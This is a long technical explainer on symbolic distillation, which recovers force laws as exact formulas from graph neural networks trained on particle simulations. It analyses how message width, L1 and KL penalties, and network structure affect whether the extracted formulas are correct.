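# How bottlenecks, sparsity penalties and built-in structure let exact formulas be extracted from neural networks

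## Replacing part of a trained network with a formula

Symbolic distillation turns part of a trained neural network into a short algebraic formula. A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of numbers, which training adjusts so that the outputs match some data. The trained network may predict very well even though a reader can't tell what rule it follows. To distil it, a researcher picks one part, records its inputs and outputs over a few thousand examples, and searches for a formula that gives the same outputs. The formula can then replace that part of the network.

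Much of the evidence comes from physics. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained networks on simulated particles and then recovered the force laws from the networks. They also tried the method on a dark matter simulation, for which nobody had an exact formula to compare with. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) packages the method as software for networks written with the PyTorch programming library. *Graph Symbolic Distillation* (Yao, Reuter and Xu, 2026) applies a version of it to crystals, molecules and catalyst surfaces.

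The particle simulations are the useful test because the researchers wrote the force law themselves and can check whether the formula matches it. Sometimes the formula matches apart from a change of coordinates, but other times it is a rough approximation or nonsense. The result depends heavily on how the researchers built and trained the network.

### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and fits the constants. Symbolic regression also searches for the form. The search program stores each candidate formula as an expression tree, with an operation at each branching point and a variable or constant at each tip. For instance, the tree for Δx · (r − 1) has a multiplication at the top, with Δx on one branch and a subtraction on the other, and the subtraction branches to r and 1. The tree has five nodes, so the formula's complexity is five.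 Users can also give some operations more weight. Cranmer and colleagues counted each exponential, logarithm and if-then condition three times.

PySR, the open-source program behind SymTorch, searches for formulas by imitating natural selection. It keeps several separate populations of formulas and repeatedly draws small groups from each. It usually picks the fittest formula in a group and copies it with a change: a different operator, an extra node, one node fewer, or a branch swapped with another formula. From time to time it simplifies the formulas, tunes their constants and moves some between populations. Eureqa, the older program that Cranmer and colleagues mostly used, works on the same principle.

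The program lists the best formula it found at each level of complexity. It scores each formula by taking the drop in the logarithm of the error from the previous, simpler formula and dividing it by the added complexity, then selects the formula with the highest score.

Here is part of such a list from Cranmer and colleagues, for a two-dimensional simulation with a 1/r² force. m₂ is the mass of the body exerting the force, Δx and Δy are the displacements between the two bodies, and r is the distance between them. A correct formula would be a weighted sum of m₂Δx/r³ and m₂Δy/r³, possibly plus a constant. The scores in the last column are calculated from the published errors.

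| Complexity | Formula | Mean absolute error | Drop in log error per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −184Δy/r² | 913.8 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142m₂Δy/r³ | 160.3 | 0.44 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 131.4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 69.4 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 42.3 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

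On these figures, the formula at complexity 12 scores highest, although it has only the right dependence on mass and distance and no Δx term. The formula at complexity 20 has both terms and about a ninth of the error, but scores slightly lower. The selection rule can therefore reject a nearly correct formula that the search has found. PySR now has a partial safeguard. According to its *API Reference*, the default setting applies the score only to formulas whose loss is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one. In the list above, that would leave complexities 20 and 22, and the formula at 20 would be selected.

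### Why not search the raw data?

A program can search for formulas directly from inputs and outputs, without a network, but PySR's *Toy Examples with Code* warns that this kind of search does very poorly with many input variables, and that even ten may be too many. A handful of particles, each with a position, a velocity and a mass, has well over ten.

Cranmer and colleagues tried it anyway. They gave Eureqa the features of every particle in a six-body system under a 1/r² force and let it run until it stopped improving. For the acceleration of particle 2 along the x axis, it returned

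ẍ₂ = 0.426/(367y₄ − 1470) + 2.88×10⁵x₁/(2.08×10³y₄ + 446y₄²) − 5.98×10⁻⁵x₆ − 109x₁

where the subscripts are particle numbers. The fit was poor, and the equation is physically meaningless. It contains no masses and no distances. Particles 3 and 5 have no effect, and neither does the position of particle 2 itself.

A count of the candidates shows why. Suppose a target z depends on a hundred input vectors x₁, …, x₁₀₀ in this way:

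z = f( g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀) )

In the example that Cranmer and colleagues give, g adds an exponential of one entry to a cosine of another, and f squares the total. The data contain the x's and z but never the sum in between, so the program can test a guess at g only together with a guess at f. If there are 10⁹ plausible formulas for each function, that makes 10¹⁸ pairs. Now train a network with the same layout, one small network in the place of g and another in the place of f. The values in between become available, and the program can fit the two functions one at a time, with 2×10⁹ candidates in all. At a million candidates a second, the separate searches would take about half an hour and the joint search about 30,000 years. (Real programs do not try every candidate, so this gives the scale of the difficulty and not an actual running time.)

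The saving is useful only if the small network in place of g has learned g, or something close to it. Training checks only the final output z, and many different pairs of functions can give the same z. A network can therefore predict perfectly without containing anything that resembles g.

The case against raw search is also a little weaker than it was in 2020. *Searching with template expressions*, a tutorial for SymbolicRegression.jl, the engine underneath PySR, explains how a user can now impose a known structure on the symbolic search without a network. Its worked example searches for a magnetic field that depends only on time and a drag coefficient that depends only on temperature, given just the total force on a particle. Such a template narrows the search a great deal, but it does not supply the intermediate values, so the program still has to evaluate the unknown functions together.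 Eureqa failed on six bodies without a template, so its failure does not show how a templated search would do on the same data.

### Graph networks beside Newtonian mechanics

For particles, a graph network splits the problem up by treating each body as a node and each pair of interacting bodies as an edge. Each of its three steps has a counterpart in Newton's mechanics. Below, vᵢ stands for the position, velocity, mass and charge of body i, which the network receives as input.

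| | Graph network | Newtonian mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| For each pair | message eᵢⱼ = φᵉ(vᵢ, vⱼ) | force Fᵢⱼ on body i from body j |
| For each body, over all the others | summed message ēᵢ = Σⱼ eᵢⱼ | net force Fᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ |
| For each body | predicted acceleration âᵢ = φᵛ(vᵢ, ēᵢ) | acceleration aᵢ = Fᵢ/mᵢ |

The edge function φᵉ and the node function φᵛ are both ordinary small networks. In the 2020 experiments, each had two hidden layers of 300 units. The sum between them has no learned parameters. A message is a vector, or list of numbers, and the designer chooses how many components it has.

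The network resembles Newtonian mechanics only in its layout. During training, it receives the true accelerations but never the forces. Its messages may have a hundred components, whereas a force has two or three, and both functions can take any form that improves the prediction. The edge function might compute the force, or it might only pass on the sender's mass and position in scrambled form and leave the node function to calculate the force, as far as summing the messages allows.

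Cranmer and colleagues trained the network and then picked the message component that varied most across pairs of bodies. They recorded 5,000 examples of that component with the properties of the two bodies, and replaced the raw coordinates with Δx, Δy and r to make the search easier. They then used Eureqa to search for a formula. The full procedure also replaces the node function with a formula and refits all the constants to the original data, so that small errors from the two rounds of fitting don't accumulate. Yao and colleagues go further and replace every learned step of a longer network with formulas, one output at a time, while keeping the sums and averages between the steps unchanged.

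### Three degrees of exactness

Papers in this field often say that a method "recovers" a law, but they use the word for at least three outcomes. A simulated spring shows how much these outcomes differ.

Take two bodies joined by a spring with rest length 1 and potential energy (r − 1)². Differentiating the energy gives a force of size 2(r − 1) along the line between the bodies, and multiplying by Δx/r gives its x component:

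Fₓ = 2(1 − 1/r)Δx

The y component has the same form, with Δy in place of Δx. Δx is measured from the body the force acts on to the body that exerts it, so the spring pulls when r is greater than 1 and pushes when r is less than 1.

**The right form, after a linear transformation.** From a network trained on two-dimensional springs with a penalty on large messages, Cranmer and colleagues extracted

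0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Apart from rounding and a tiny constant, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r), which equals 0.30Fₓ + 0.68F_y. The message component is a fixed mixture of the two force components. The weights 0.30 and 0.68 mean nothing physically, because the node function can undo any such mixing, and another training run could give different ones. (The form that the paper prints as the expected answer lacks the division by r. The extracted formula has it, and agrees with the potential used in the simulation.)

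**The right form with the right constants.** Tan and colleagues got this from a network whose messages had two components:

(1/r − 0.9995)(1.856Δx + 0.886Δy) + 0.032

The weights on Δx and Δy are again arbitrary, but the number 0.9995 is not, because it sets the distance at which the spring exerts no force, and mixing the force components cannot change that distance. The first bracket is zero at r = 1.0005, compared with a true rest length of 1. The spring's stiffness, the factor of 2 in the true law, is absorbed into the weights and cannot be recovered from the message alone. So for a hidden quantity like a message, we can only check the constants that a linear transformation leaves unchanged. The formula with 0.60 and 1.36 also does well by that test, though less precisely. When the distilled part outputs a physical quantity directly, such as a temperature, there is no hidden mixing and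 every constant can be checked.

**A numerical fit with the wrong form.** For springs in three dimensions, with a different penalty on the messages, the search returned

0.57Δy + 0.32Δz

This describes a spring with no rest length. It leaves out the factor 1 − 1/r, which is 0.9 when the bodies are ten units apart, 0.5 at two units, and negative below one unit. A formula like this could fit quite well on a sample of widely separated bodies. But when the bodies are less than one unit apart, it predicts that the spring pulls them together, when the real spring pushes them apart.

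Error figures alone cannot distinguish a formula of this last kind from a true law, and outside simulations they may be the only evidence available. In a study of how strongly molecules stick to metal surfaces, Yao and colleagues cut one distilled model from 1,912 coefficients and terms to 801, and its typical error rose from 0.23 to 0.27 electronvolts. The simpler model may well be worth the added error, but there is no known law to compare either version with.

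### What must happen in training

Researchers have proposed four answers to how they must build and train a network so that the formula has the right form, and the right constants where those can be checked. Each answer is a claim about inductive bias, which is whatever in a network's design or training makes it more likely to reach some solutions that fit the data than others.

The earliest method is to fix the number of components in the message. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, gave the message as many components as the force has, to encourage the network to use the message to represent the force. *Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) describes an even tighter limit, typically one or two components, partly to narrow the search for a formula.

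Another view is that researchers don't need to know the width beforehand, because they can find it during training by penalizing the messages or by gradually removing components that hardly vary.

On the third view, the overall structure matters most, and the designer should copy it from the problem so that each part of the network has a single job. Tan and colleagues warn that without such structure, a network may split one function across several parts, leaving no single part with a meaningful formula to find.

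The fourth view is that weak, general constraints can be enough, even in a network with no forces or pairs built into its layout. A 2025 experiment cited by Tan and colleagues is a hard case for this view. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the motions of planets. The predictions were accurate, but the force laws that symbolic regression derived from them varied from sample to sample, and none was Newton's.

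## Limiting messages to the dimension of the force

The case for narrow messages rests on a short argument about sums. According to this argument, if a network predicts perfectly and its messages have as many components as the force, then the messages must be linear transformations of the force, and the edge function would contain the force law. Cranmer and colleagues published the argument in 2019 as an informal sketch, and the 2020 paper and the SymTorch paper both repeat it almost unchanged.

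The published argument requires perfect predictions for any number of bodies, but the networks were trained on a fixed number. A slightly weaker version holds without that condition, and it also shows what goes wrong when the message is too wide.

### From added forces to linear messages

Pick one body and hold its own position, velocity and mass fixed. The node function then depends only on the summed message, so call it φ. Neighbour k exerts a force fₖ on the body, and the edge function outputs a message eₖ for that pair. The published derivations ignore the receiver's mass, which is harmless here because for a single body it only rescales φ. The argument then runs:

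1. Forces add, so the net force is f₁ + … + fₙ.
2. The predictions are perfect, so φ(e₁ + … + eₙ) = f₁ + … + fₙ.
3. They are perfect for any number of bodies, including a single neighbour, so φ(eₖ) = fₖ.
4. Substituting this into the line above gives φ(e₁ + … + eₙ) = φ(e₁) + … + φ(eₙ). In other words, φ is additive.
5. An additive function is linear, so φ multiplies the summed message by some matrix A.
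6. If the message and the force have the same number of components, A is square and has an inverse, so eₖ = A⁻¹fₖ.

The argument assumes that the forces from separate pairs add. They do in these simulations, because the program computes a force for each pair and sums them. The argument would fail in a system where the force between two bodies depended on the position of a third.

Some additive functions are not linear, but those are discontinuous everywhere, and the networks in these experiments compute continuous functions. The papers also treat matching dimensions as enough to give a matrix an inverse, although some square matrices have none. For example, a matrix that flattens the plane onto a line can't be inverted. The matrix here must have an inverse because the forces point in every direction, and a matrix that flattened any of them could not give the right answers.

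The argument is weakest where it relies on "any number of bodies". Cranmer and colleagues trained on gravitational systems of six bodies, so every body always had five neighbours. Tan and colleagues trained on four bodies, so every body had three. In both studies, the node function never received a single message on its own, so training did not push φ(eₖ) towards fₖ.

### When the number of neighbours never changes

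Suppose instead that the receiver always has n neighbours, with n at least 2, and that each neighbour can vary independently of the others. Imagine two possible neighbours that produce the same message but exert different forces. Swapping one for the other would change the net force and leave the summed message as it was, so the prediction would be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Perfect predictions therefore require that the message determine the force. Write g for the function that turns one into the other. Then

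φ(e₁ + … + eₙ) = g(e₁) + … + g(eₙ)

This is a version of Pexider's equation, φ(x + y) = g(x) + h(y). *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation*, a 2010 survey, gives its solutions under mild conditions: all three functions are the same linear function with different constants added. To see why, take a small amount δ out of one message, b, and add it to another, a. The sum stays the same, so the net force must too, and therefore

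g(a + δ) − g(a) = g(b) − g(b − δ)

The right-hand side does not contain *a*, so a step of δ changes the force by the same amount wherever the step starts. A continuous function with this property is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant.

The general theorem goes back to Radó and Baker. Leonetti and Schwaiger (2019), in *The general linear equation on open connected sets*, prove it for any fixed n of at least 2, provided that the combinations of messages fill an open connected region. "Open" means that from any point there is room to move a little in every direction. For continuous functions and a shared g, the result is

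f = Ae + c  and  φ(s) = As + nc

where s is the summed message and c is a constant vector. So the messages are still linear transformations of the force, apart from an offset: e = A⁻¹(f − c). (With n = 1 the argument has no grip at all. A network that only ever saw pairs of bodies could use the cube of the force as its message, and the node function could take the cube root.)

The offset doesn't affect predictions for training examples with n neighbours, because the node function always adds back the same total, nc. With N neighbours, the predicted net force is off by (n − N)c, so the error grows with every extra body. The spring formula that Tan and colleagues extracted ends with a constant of 0.032, and their networks trained on three neighbours. If that constant is a real offset and not fitting error, then with ten neighbours the first component of the summed message would be about 0.22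 away from what the node function corrects for. Training on systems of different sizes should remove the offset, since a fixed correction can't be right for two values of n unless c is zero.

If messages have as many dimensions as the force, they fill an open region. This is because different forces need different messages, and a continuous function from a D-dimensional region into D-dimensional space that never repeats a value covers an open region, by a theorem called invariance of domain. A network with continuous functions and perfect predictions therefore can't use an elaborate encoding at the matching width, which Cranmer and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 as something a network might still find.

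Real predictions are never perfect, but the argument still holds approximately if every predicted net force is within ε of the truth. Moving δ from one message to another leaves the prediction unchanged, so the true net force can change by at most 2ε, and the function g is then nearly affine. However, training minimizes average error, and a network with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare close encounters, where a 1/r² force is largest.

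The theorem also leaves part of the results unexplained. Its derivation holds the receiver's state fixed, so A and c may differ from one receiver to the next. Cranmer and colleagues acknowledged this in 2020 when they described the node function as linear "conditioned on" the receiver's state. Because the edge function also takes the receiver's state as an input, it could multiply every force by one plus the receiver's speed, and the node function could divide by the same number. The predictions would be perfect, but no single set of weights would turn forces into messages for all receivers. Dividing by the receiver's mass is a harmless example of the same freedom, and it does appear in the extracted formulas. In the experiments, one fixed set of weights fit the messages of every body. The theorem doesn't explain that consistency across receivers, which presumably comes from a tendency in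 training towards simpler functions.

### What one extra component makes possible

Now make the message one component wider than the force. Let each neighbour have a single property u, let the force be one-dimensional with f = u³, and let the message be (u, u²). For two neighbours with properties u and v, the summed message has components

p₁ = u + v  and  p₂ = u² + v²

The net force is u³ + v³, which factors into (u + v)(u² − uv + v²). The product uv equals (p₁² − p₂)/2, so the node function can calculate the net force from the two sums alone:

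φ(p₁, p₂) = (3p₁p₂ − p₁³)/2

This is exact for every pair of neighbours. Yet no weighted sum of u and u², even with a constant added, equals u³. The network would predict perfectly, but a symbolic search on its messages would return u and u², neither of which is the force law.

| Neighbours (values of u) | p₁ | p₂ | Output of the node function | True net force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
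| 1, 3 | 4 | 10 | 28 | 28 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 14 | 18 | 36 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | −8 | 4 |

The rule is also correct for a single neighbour, so it satisfies φ(e) = f, the condition the published argument relies on. It is additive for any two messages that can occur, but it still isn't linear. The possible messages all lie on a parabola, and a function can be additive for points on a parabola without being additive elsewhere. The repaired argument fails for the same reason. Adding δ to one message and subtracting it from another generally moves them off the parabola, which produces messages that no neighbour could have.

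The trick fails with a third neighbour. If predictions were perfect for every number of neighbours, each component of the force would have to be a weighted sum of the message's components, even in a wide message, because the sums of enough messages fill an open region. So a narrow message matters most when the training data have a fixed and fairly small number of bodies, as they did in all of these experiments.

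The example also shows that a good linear fit proves little. If u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best linear combination of u, u² and a constant explains 99.6% of the variance in u³. Comparing the messages with the true force would therefore show an almost perfect match, even though the network fails completely on three neighbours.

### How much width does this need?

Cranmer and colleagues described the same kind of cheating in 2019, with an edge function that copies the sender's properties into the message. The network adds the messages before the node function receives them, so plain copying would lose information. For example, neighbours at positions 1 and 3 give the same total as two neighbours at position 2. Including the squares of the positions in the messages distinguishes the two cases, because the squares add up to 10 and 8.

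With more neighbours, the edge function needs more powers. The sums of the first n powers of n numbers determine those numbers, apart from their order. *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) restates the proof and points out that the map from the sums back to the numbers is continuous. A message (u, u², …, uⁿ) therefore allows the node function to reconstruct all n neighbours and compute any continuous function of them, while the edge function computes only powers, whatever the force law.

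Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limitations of Representing Functions on Sets*, proved that n components are also the minimum if the method has to work for every continuous function of n numbers that ignores their order. Their proof considers the function that returns the largest number. If two sets give the same sum, they give the same output, so their largest elements match. Removing that element from both leaves equal sums, so the next largest elements also match, and so on. Different sets must therefore have different sums. This is impossible with fewer than n components, because a continuous function cannot map an n-dimensional region into fewer dimensions without giving two points the same value. A follow-up, *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021), shows that some functions can't even be approximated if the sum has too few components.

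These limits depend on continuity. If the possible neighbours came from a numbered list, neighbour number c could have the one-component message 4⁻ᶜ, and the base-4 digits of the sum would show exactly which neighbours were present. Wagstaff and colleagues discuss this construction and show that such codes must be discontinuous almost everywhere when the inputs are real numbers. A neural network can't represent such a function, so limiting a message's width can still restrict what it contains.

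A body in a simulation has several properties, so the required width is larger. Wang and colleagues showed that n⁴d² components are enough for n neighbours with d properties each, whereas the number needed in earlier constructions grew exponentially. In *Embedding Dimension Lower Bounds for Universality of Deep Sets and Janossy Pooling*, Sved, Nambiar and Siegel (2026) prove that at least d(n − 1) components are necessary and cite an earlier result by Dym and Gortler that as few as 2nd + 1 are sufficient.

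For six bodies in three dimensions, each receiver has five neighbours, and each neighbour has four properties that affect gravity: three coordinates and a mass. The limits are then 16 and 41. For eight bodies that also have charges, the limits are 30 and 71. The unconstrained networks of 2020 had messages with 100 components, enough to fully describe every neighbour's position, mass and charge even in the largest of those simulations.

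A message with fewer than 16 components need not contain the force. The lower limit applies to a code that must work for every continuous function, but the net force is one function and needs only three components. With between three and 16 components, a network may be able to avoid putting the force in its messages for some force laws and not for others. The number of relevant properties gives a more useful boundary. Networks like these are piecewise linear, and a piecewise linear function of four properties can't fill a region of more than four dimensions. If the message has more than four components, its possible values must therefore lie on a thin surface, like the parabola in the example, and the proof that the messages are linear no longer applies.

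Partial cheating may take even less width than the theorems suggest. Wagstaff and colleagues trained networks to predict the median of a set, which a narrow sum can't represent exactly. As they widened the sum, the error fell, then levelled off at a width that grew roughly in line with the size of the set but stayed below it. They attribute this to the networks learning to estimate the median only for the distributions they were trained on. A graph network could do something similar with forces.

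### The 2019 experiments

Cranmer and colleagues tested the narrow message on four simulated systems:

- six bodies in two dimensions with a 1/r force
- six bodies in two dimensions with a 1/r² force
- six bodies in three dimensions with a 1/r² force
- a string of ten nodes in two dimensions, with both ends fixed, an r² force between nodes and gravity acting on the whole string.

The 100,000 simulations had random masses and starting conditions, and each lasted 1,000 time steps. The edge and node functions each had three hidden layers of 128 units. The message had two components in the two-dimensional simulations and three in the three-dimensional ones. The networks trained on changes in velocity.

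After training, the researchers recorded the messages from 1,000 new simulations of each system and fitted each message component as a weighted sum of the true force components. They reported a linear relation in all four systems. The hidden offset could also occur in the string system. If the string's graph joins only adjacent nodes, every free node has exactly two neighbours, so the network could add half of a constant pull of gravity to each message without changing its predictions.

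For the 1/r system they also ran Eureqa on the first message component, with the displacements, the distance and the sender's mass as inputs and only the four arithmetic operations. The formula with the best score was

(0.46m₂Δy − 1.55m₂Δx)/r²

The true force has components proportional to m₂Δx/r² and m₂Δy/r², since dividing Δx or Δy by r gives the direction and dividing by r again gives the 1/r law. The extracted formula is a weighted sum of the two, and its weights roughly match those from the linear fit, even though the linear fit used the true force and Eureqa had no access to it. The formula has no constant term, so any offset the network added to that message component was too small to justify one.

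This recovers the formula exactly, but only for one component in one system. For the other three systems, the 2019 evidence is only the linear fit, and even a good fit is weaker evidence than a formula. The broader comparisons in 2020 and 2026 also included fixed-width messages, which matched the force closely in both.

Cranmer and colleagues then tested whether narrow messages help when the number of bodies changes. They trained networks with several message widths on the three-dimensional 1/r² force, once with six bodies and once with four, and tested them on systems of other sizes. When the message was wider than the force, the error rose sharply as they added bodies. Networks with two or three message components generalized better. The researchers suggested that the wide networks had split the force law between the edge function and the node function.

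That explanation fits the (u, u²) example, where the prediction is perfect up to the training size and fails beyond it. But extra bodies also tend to push the summed messages outside the range the node function was trained on, and a node function with many inputs has more ways to extrapolate badly, even if the messages contain the force. The test doesn't separate these two causes, but one could do so by checking, before adding any bodies, whether the force is a weighted sum of the wide messages' components.

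Networks with two-component messages did well even though two components can't distinguish all three-dimensional forces. Cranmer and colleagues say that these networks learned a projection of the force. A network can therefore perform better with extra bodies even when its messages leave out part of the force, so this test is better at detecting messages with too many components than at confirming that a message is right.

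### Knowing the dimension in advance

This method requires knowing the dimension of the hidden quantity before training. That is easy for a force between particles, which has as many components as the space has dimensions, and for an energy, which is a single number. But in the dark matter study, Cranmer and colleagues did not know how many numbers one clump of matter should contribute to the prediction for another, or whether any fixed set of summed numbers would describe the effect exactly.

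If the message is too narrow, the network can't predict accurately, and its error in ordinary testing rises. If the message is too wide, predictions on systems of the training size may be as good as ever, and the training error doesn't show that the messages have stopped being forces. Cranmer and colleagues therefore suggested in 2019 that when the dimension is unknown, researchers can keep reducing the width until the predictions get worse. This means training a new network for each width and deciding how much extra error counts as worse, which may not be obvious when two components give a tolerable approximation to a three-dimensional force.

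## Penalties and pruning that find the dimension during training

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues proposed a way to find an unknown dimension in a single training run. The network starts with far more message components than it should need, and an extra term in the training loss penalizes unnecessary ones. The aim was to confine the messages to the smallest space that the calculation requires. They tried one penalty on the size of the messages and another on their precision. Tan and colleagues later added pruning, which switches components off on a schedule.

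If the surplus components end up carrying no information, the network is effectively narrow, and the argument for linear messages applies to it. So it matters how each method empties the surplus components and whether the method or the researcher decides how many remain.

### The L1 penalty

The L1 network of 2020 has the same 100-component messages as the unconstrained network. Only the loss differs, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

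loss = prediction error + 10⁻² × (average over pairs of Σⱼ|eⱼ|) + 10⁻⁸ × Σw²

The prediction error is the average absolute error in the accelerations, eⱼ is component j of a message, and w runs over all the weights in the network. The last term, weight decay, penalizes large weights and appears in every version.

The absolute-value penalty pushes a component towards zero equally hard however small it gets, so a component that doesn't improve predictions keeps shrinking. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, also divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so even a weak penalty can shrink such a component quickly.

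It is less obvious why the network should gather a useful signal into a few components. Suppose it has to pass on a single number s. Component j carries aⱼs, and the node function multiplies it by a readout weight bⱼ, where Σbⱼ² is at most B². The signal arrives intact if Σaⱼbⱼ = 1, and the L1 penalty is |s|Σ|aⱼ|.

- With one component, b = B and a = 1/B, so the cost is |s|/B.
- With the signal spread evenly over k components, each b is B/√k and each a is 1/(B√k), so the cost is √k|s|/B.

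Spreading the signal over all 100 components therefore gives a penalty ten times as large as putting it all in one. No arrangement has a lower penalty than a single component, because Σaⱼbⱼ cannot exceed B times Σ|aⱼ|.

This result holds only with the limit B. If the readout weights are unbounded, training can halve every message and double every readout weight, which halves the penalty without changing the predictions. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, whether the signal occupies one component or 100.

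Weight decay limits the readout weights only loosely. For a signal of typical size 1 spread over k components, the L1 penalty and weight decay together add 10⁻²√k/B + 10⁻⁸B² to the loss. With one component, this sum is smallest at a B of about 79, where it is 0.00019. With 100 components, it is smallest at about 171, where it is 0.00088. Concentrating the signal in one component instead of 100 therefore lowers the loss by about 0.0007, which is small compared with the L1 network's prediction error of 0.045 on two-dimensional springs. The real reduction may be even smaller, since the network can use smaller weights by spreading the amplification over several layers.

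The course of training probably matters more than this final balance. In the same simplified model, the prediction error pushes aⱼ up in proportion to bⱼ, while the penalty pushes it down at a constant rate, so components grow if their readout weights are large enough and shrink otherwise. The readout weight also grows in proportion to aⱼ, which amplifies early differences between components. As the predictions improve, the upward push weakens and more of the marginal components drop out. A video by Cranmer and colleagues of a network training on four bodies joined by springs fits this account. It tracks the 15 components that vary most, and fewer of them remain as training continues, while the messages converge to almost exact linear combinations of the forces.

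The penalty also discourages the constant offset that messages can contain when a network is trained on a fixed number of neighbours. If a force component is positive as often as negative, the average absolute value of the message is smallest with no offset. The effect is weak, though, and the published L1 formulas still contain small constants: −0.0025 for the two-dimensional spring and −0.038 for a force that switches off at short distances.

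Starting with a wide message may also improve predictions. Of the four kinds of network that Cranmer and colleagues compared, the L1 version had the lowest prediction error in eight of 12 simulations and tied for lowest in a ninth. Under limited training time, it also did better than the network with the correct width built in. They speculated that this might be related to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network trains well partly because some small part of it happened to start from good values. A message with two components has far fewer chances of a good start than one with 100.

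Tan and colleagues kept the 100 components and the L1 coefficient of 10⁻² from the 2020 study, but their printed formulas average the penalties differently. They divide the L1 sum by the total number of message elements, and the weight decay by the number of weights in the network. If their code follows these formulas, the L1 penalty on each component would be 100 times weaker than in 2020, and the weight decay would put almost no limit on the readout.

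### How many components survive?

The particle simulations provide little evidence about whether the penalty finds the right width. To compare messages with forces, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three components that varied most, matching the number to the known dimension of the simulation. Tan and colleagues likewise took the top two. This tests whether the leading components encode the force, but not whether the others are empty.

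Cranmer and colleagues do give a count for the dark matter simulation, where nobody knew the answer beforehand. The network again had 100 message components and an L1 weight of 10⁻². After training, one component had a standard deviation of about 10⁻², and the other 99 were all below 10⁻⁸. This millionfold gap makes it easy to decide which components to count.

A penalty can also give too low a count by suppressing a useful component, but that seems unlikely here. A component with a standard deviation of 10⁻², centred on zero, adds only about 0.00008 to the loss. Prediction errors in this task were between 0.06 and 0.09, so a second component of that size would have been worthwhile if it had reduced the error by about 0.1%. Either one number per neighbour was nearly enough, or the network never learned to use a second. Training several networks from different starting points would help distinguish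 these explanations, but no simulation of this kind has a known dimension to check the count against.

### The KL penalty

The second penalty adds noise to the messages and grows as the network reduces that noise. The edge function has 200 outputs: a mean μ and the logarithm of a variance σ² for each of the 100 message components. Each time the network runs, it draws every component from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The node function receives only the sum of these sampled messages.

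The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares each component's distribution with a standard normal, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

The loss includes the sum of this over the components, averaged over pairs, with a weight of 1. A component adds nothing to the loss if it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every pair, because it is then noise that contains no information. An unused component in a KL network is therefore noise that the node function must learn to ignore, whereas under L1 it is zero.

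Both papers leave out the −1 in their KL formulas. The formulas therefore give 0.5 for an unused component and 50 for a message with 100 of them, although the 2020 text states that an unused component has a KL of 0. The missing constant doesn't affect training or the ranking of components. It matters only when someone uses the size of the penalty to measure how much information the messages contain.

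Precision is expensive. A component with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 costs

½(0 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) ≈ 1.81 nats

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. It may seem odd to pay for an accurate zero, but the sum makes this necessary. Consider a distant body that exerts almost no force. Pure noise would be the cheapest message for it, but that noise would enter the same sum as the message from a close neighbour. With n neighbours and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√n. For the seven neighbours in an eight-body simulation, that is 0.26 if every σ is 0.1 and 2.6 if every σ is 1. So each component that the network uses must be precise for every pair, including pairs that hardly interact. This is a strong reason to use few components.

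Shrinking the messages avoids the penalty under L1, but not here. Shrinking only the means loses information, and shrinking the noise along with them increases the term −ln σ². At the scale that minimizes the penalty, the average penalty on a component is ½ ln(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the ratio of the spread of the means across pairs to the noise.

Spreading a signal over several components raises the penalty even without a limit on the readout weights. When the node function averages k noisy copies, the squares of their signal-to-noise ratios add, so each copy needs a ratio of 10/√k to give 10 overall. The table compares three penalties. The L1 and squared columns are relative to a single component and assume a limit on the sum of the squared readout weights.

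| Components sharing one signal | L1 penalty | Squared penalty | KL penalty, for ρ = 10 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3 nats |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.9 nats |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 12.0 nats |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 34.7 nats |

The squared penalty does not favor fewer components. Tan and colleagues use one, with a weight of 10⁻⁴, in an experiment on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of chaotic motion, where they had already fixed the number of hidden variables at three. They call it a sparsity term, but by this calculation it shrinks the hidden variables without reducing their number.

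In theory, then, the KL penalty concentrates signals more reliably than L1. Its weakness is how heavily it penalizes precision at a weight of 1. If noise is the only source of error, the error in each component falls as C/ρ, where C depends on the strength of the forces, while the KL penalty rises roughly as ln ρ. Their sum is lowest at ρ = C, which leaves an average error of about 1 for each dimension of the force, however strong the forces are.

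This rough estimate is close to the 2020 results for the three spring-like systems. The KL networks had errors of 1.5 to 1.8 in two dimensions and 3.3 to 4.2 in three, while the unconstrained networks had errors below 0.5 on all three systems. The estimate is less accurate for the 1/r² force, where the KL errors were above 9.

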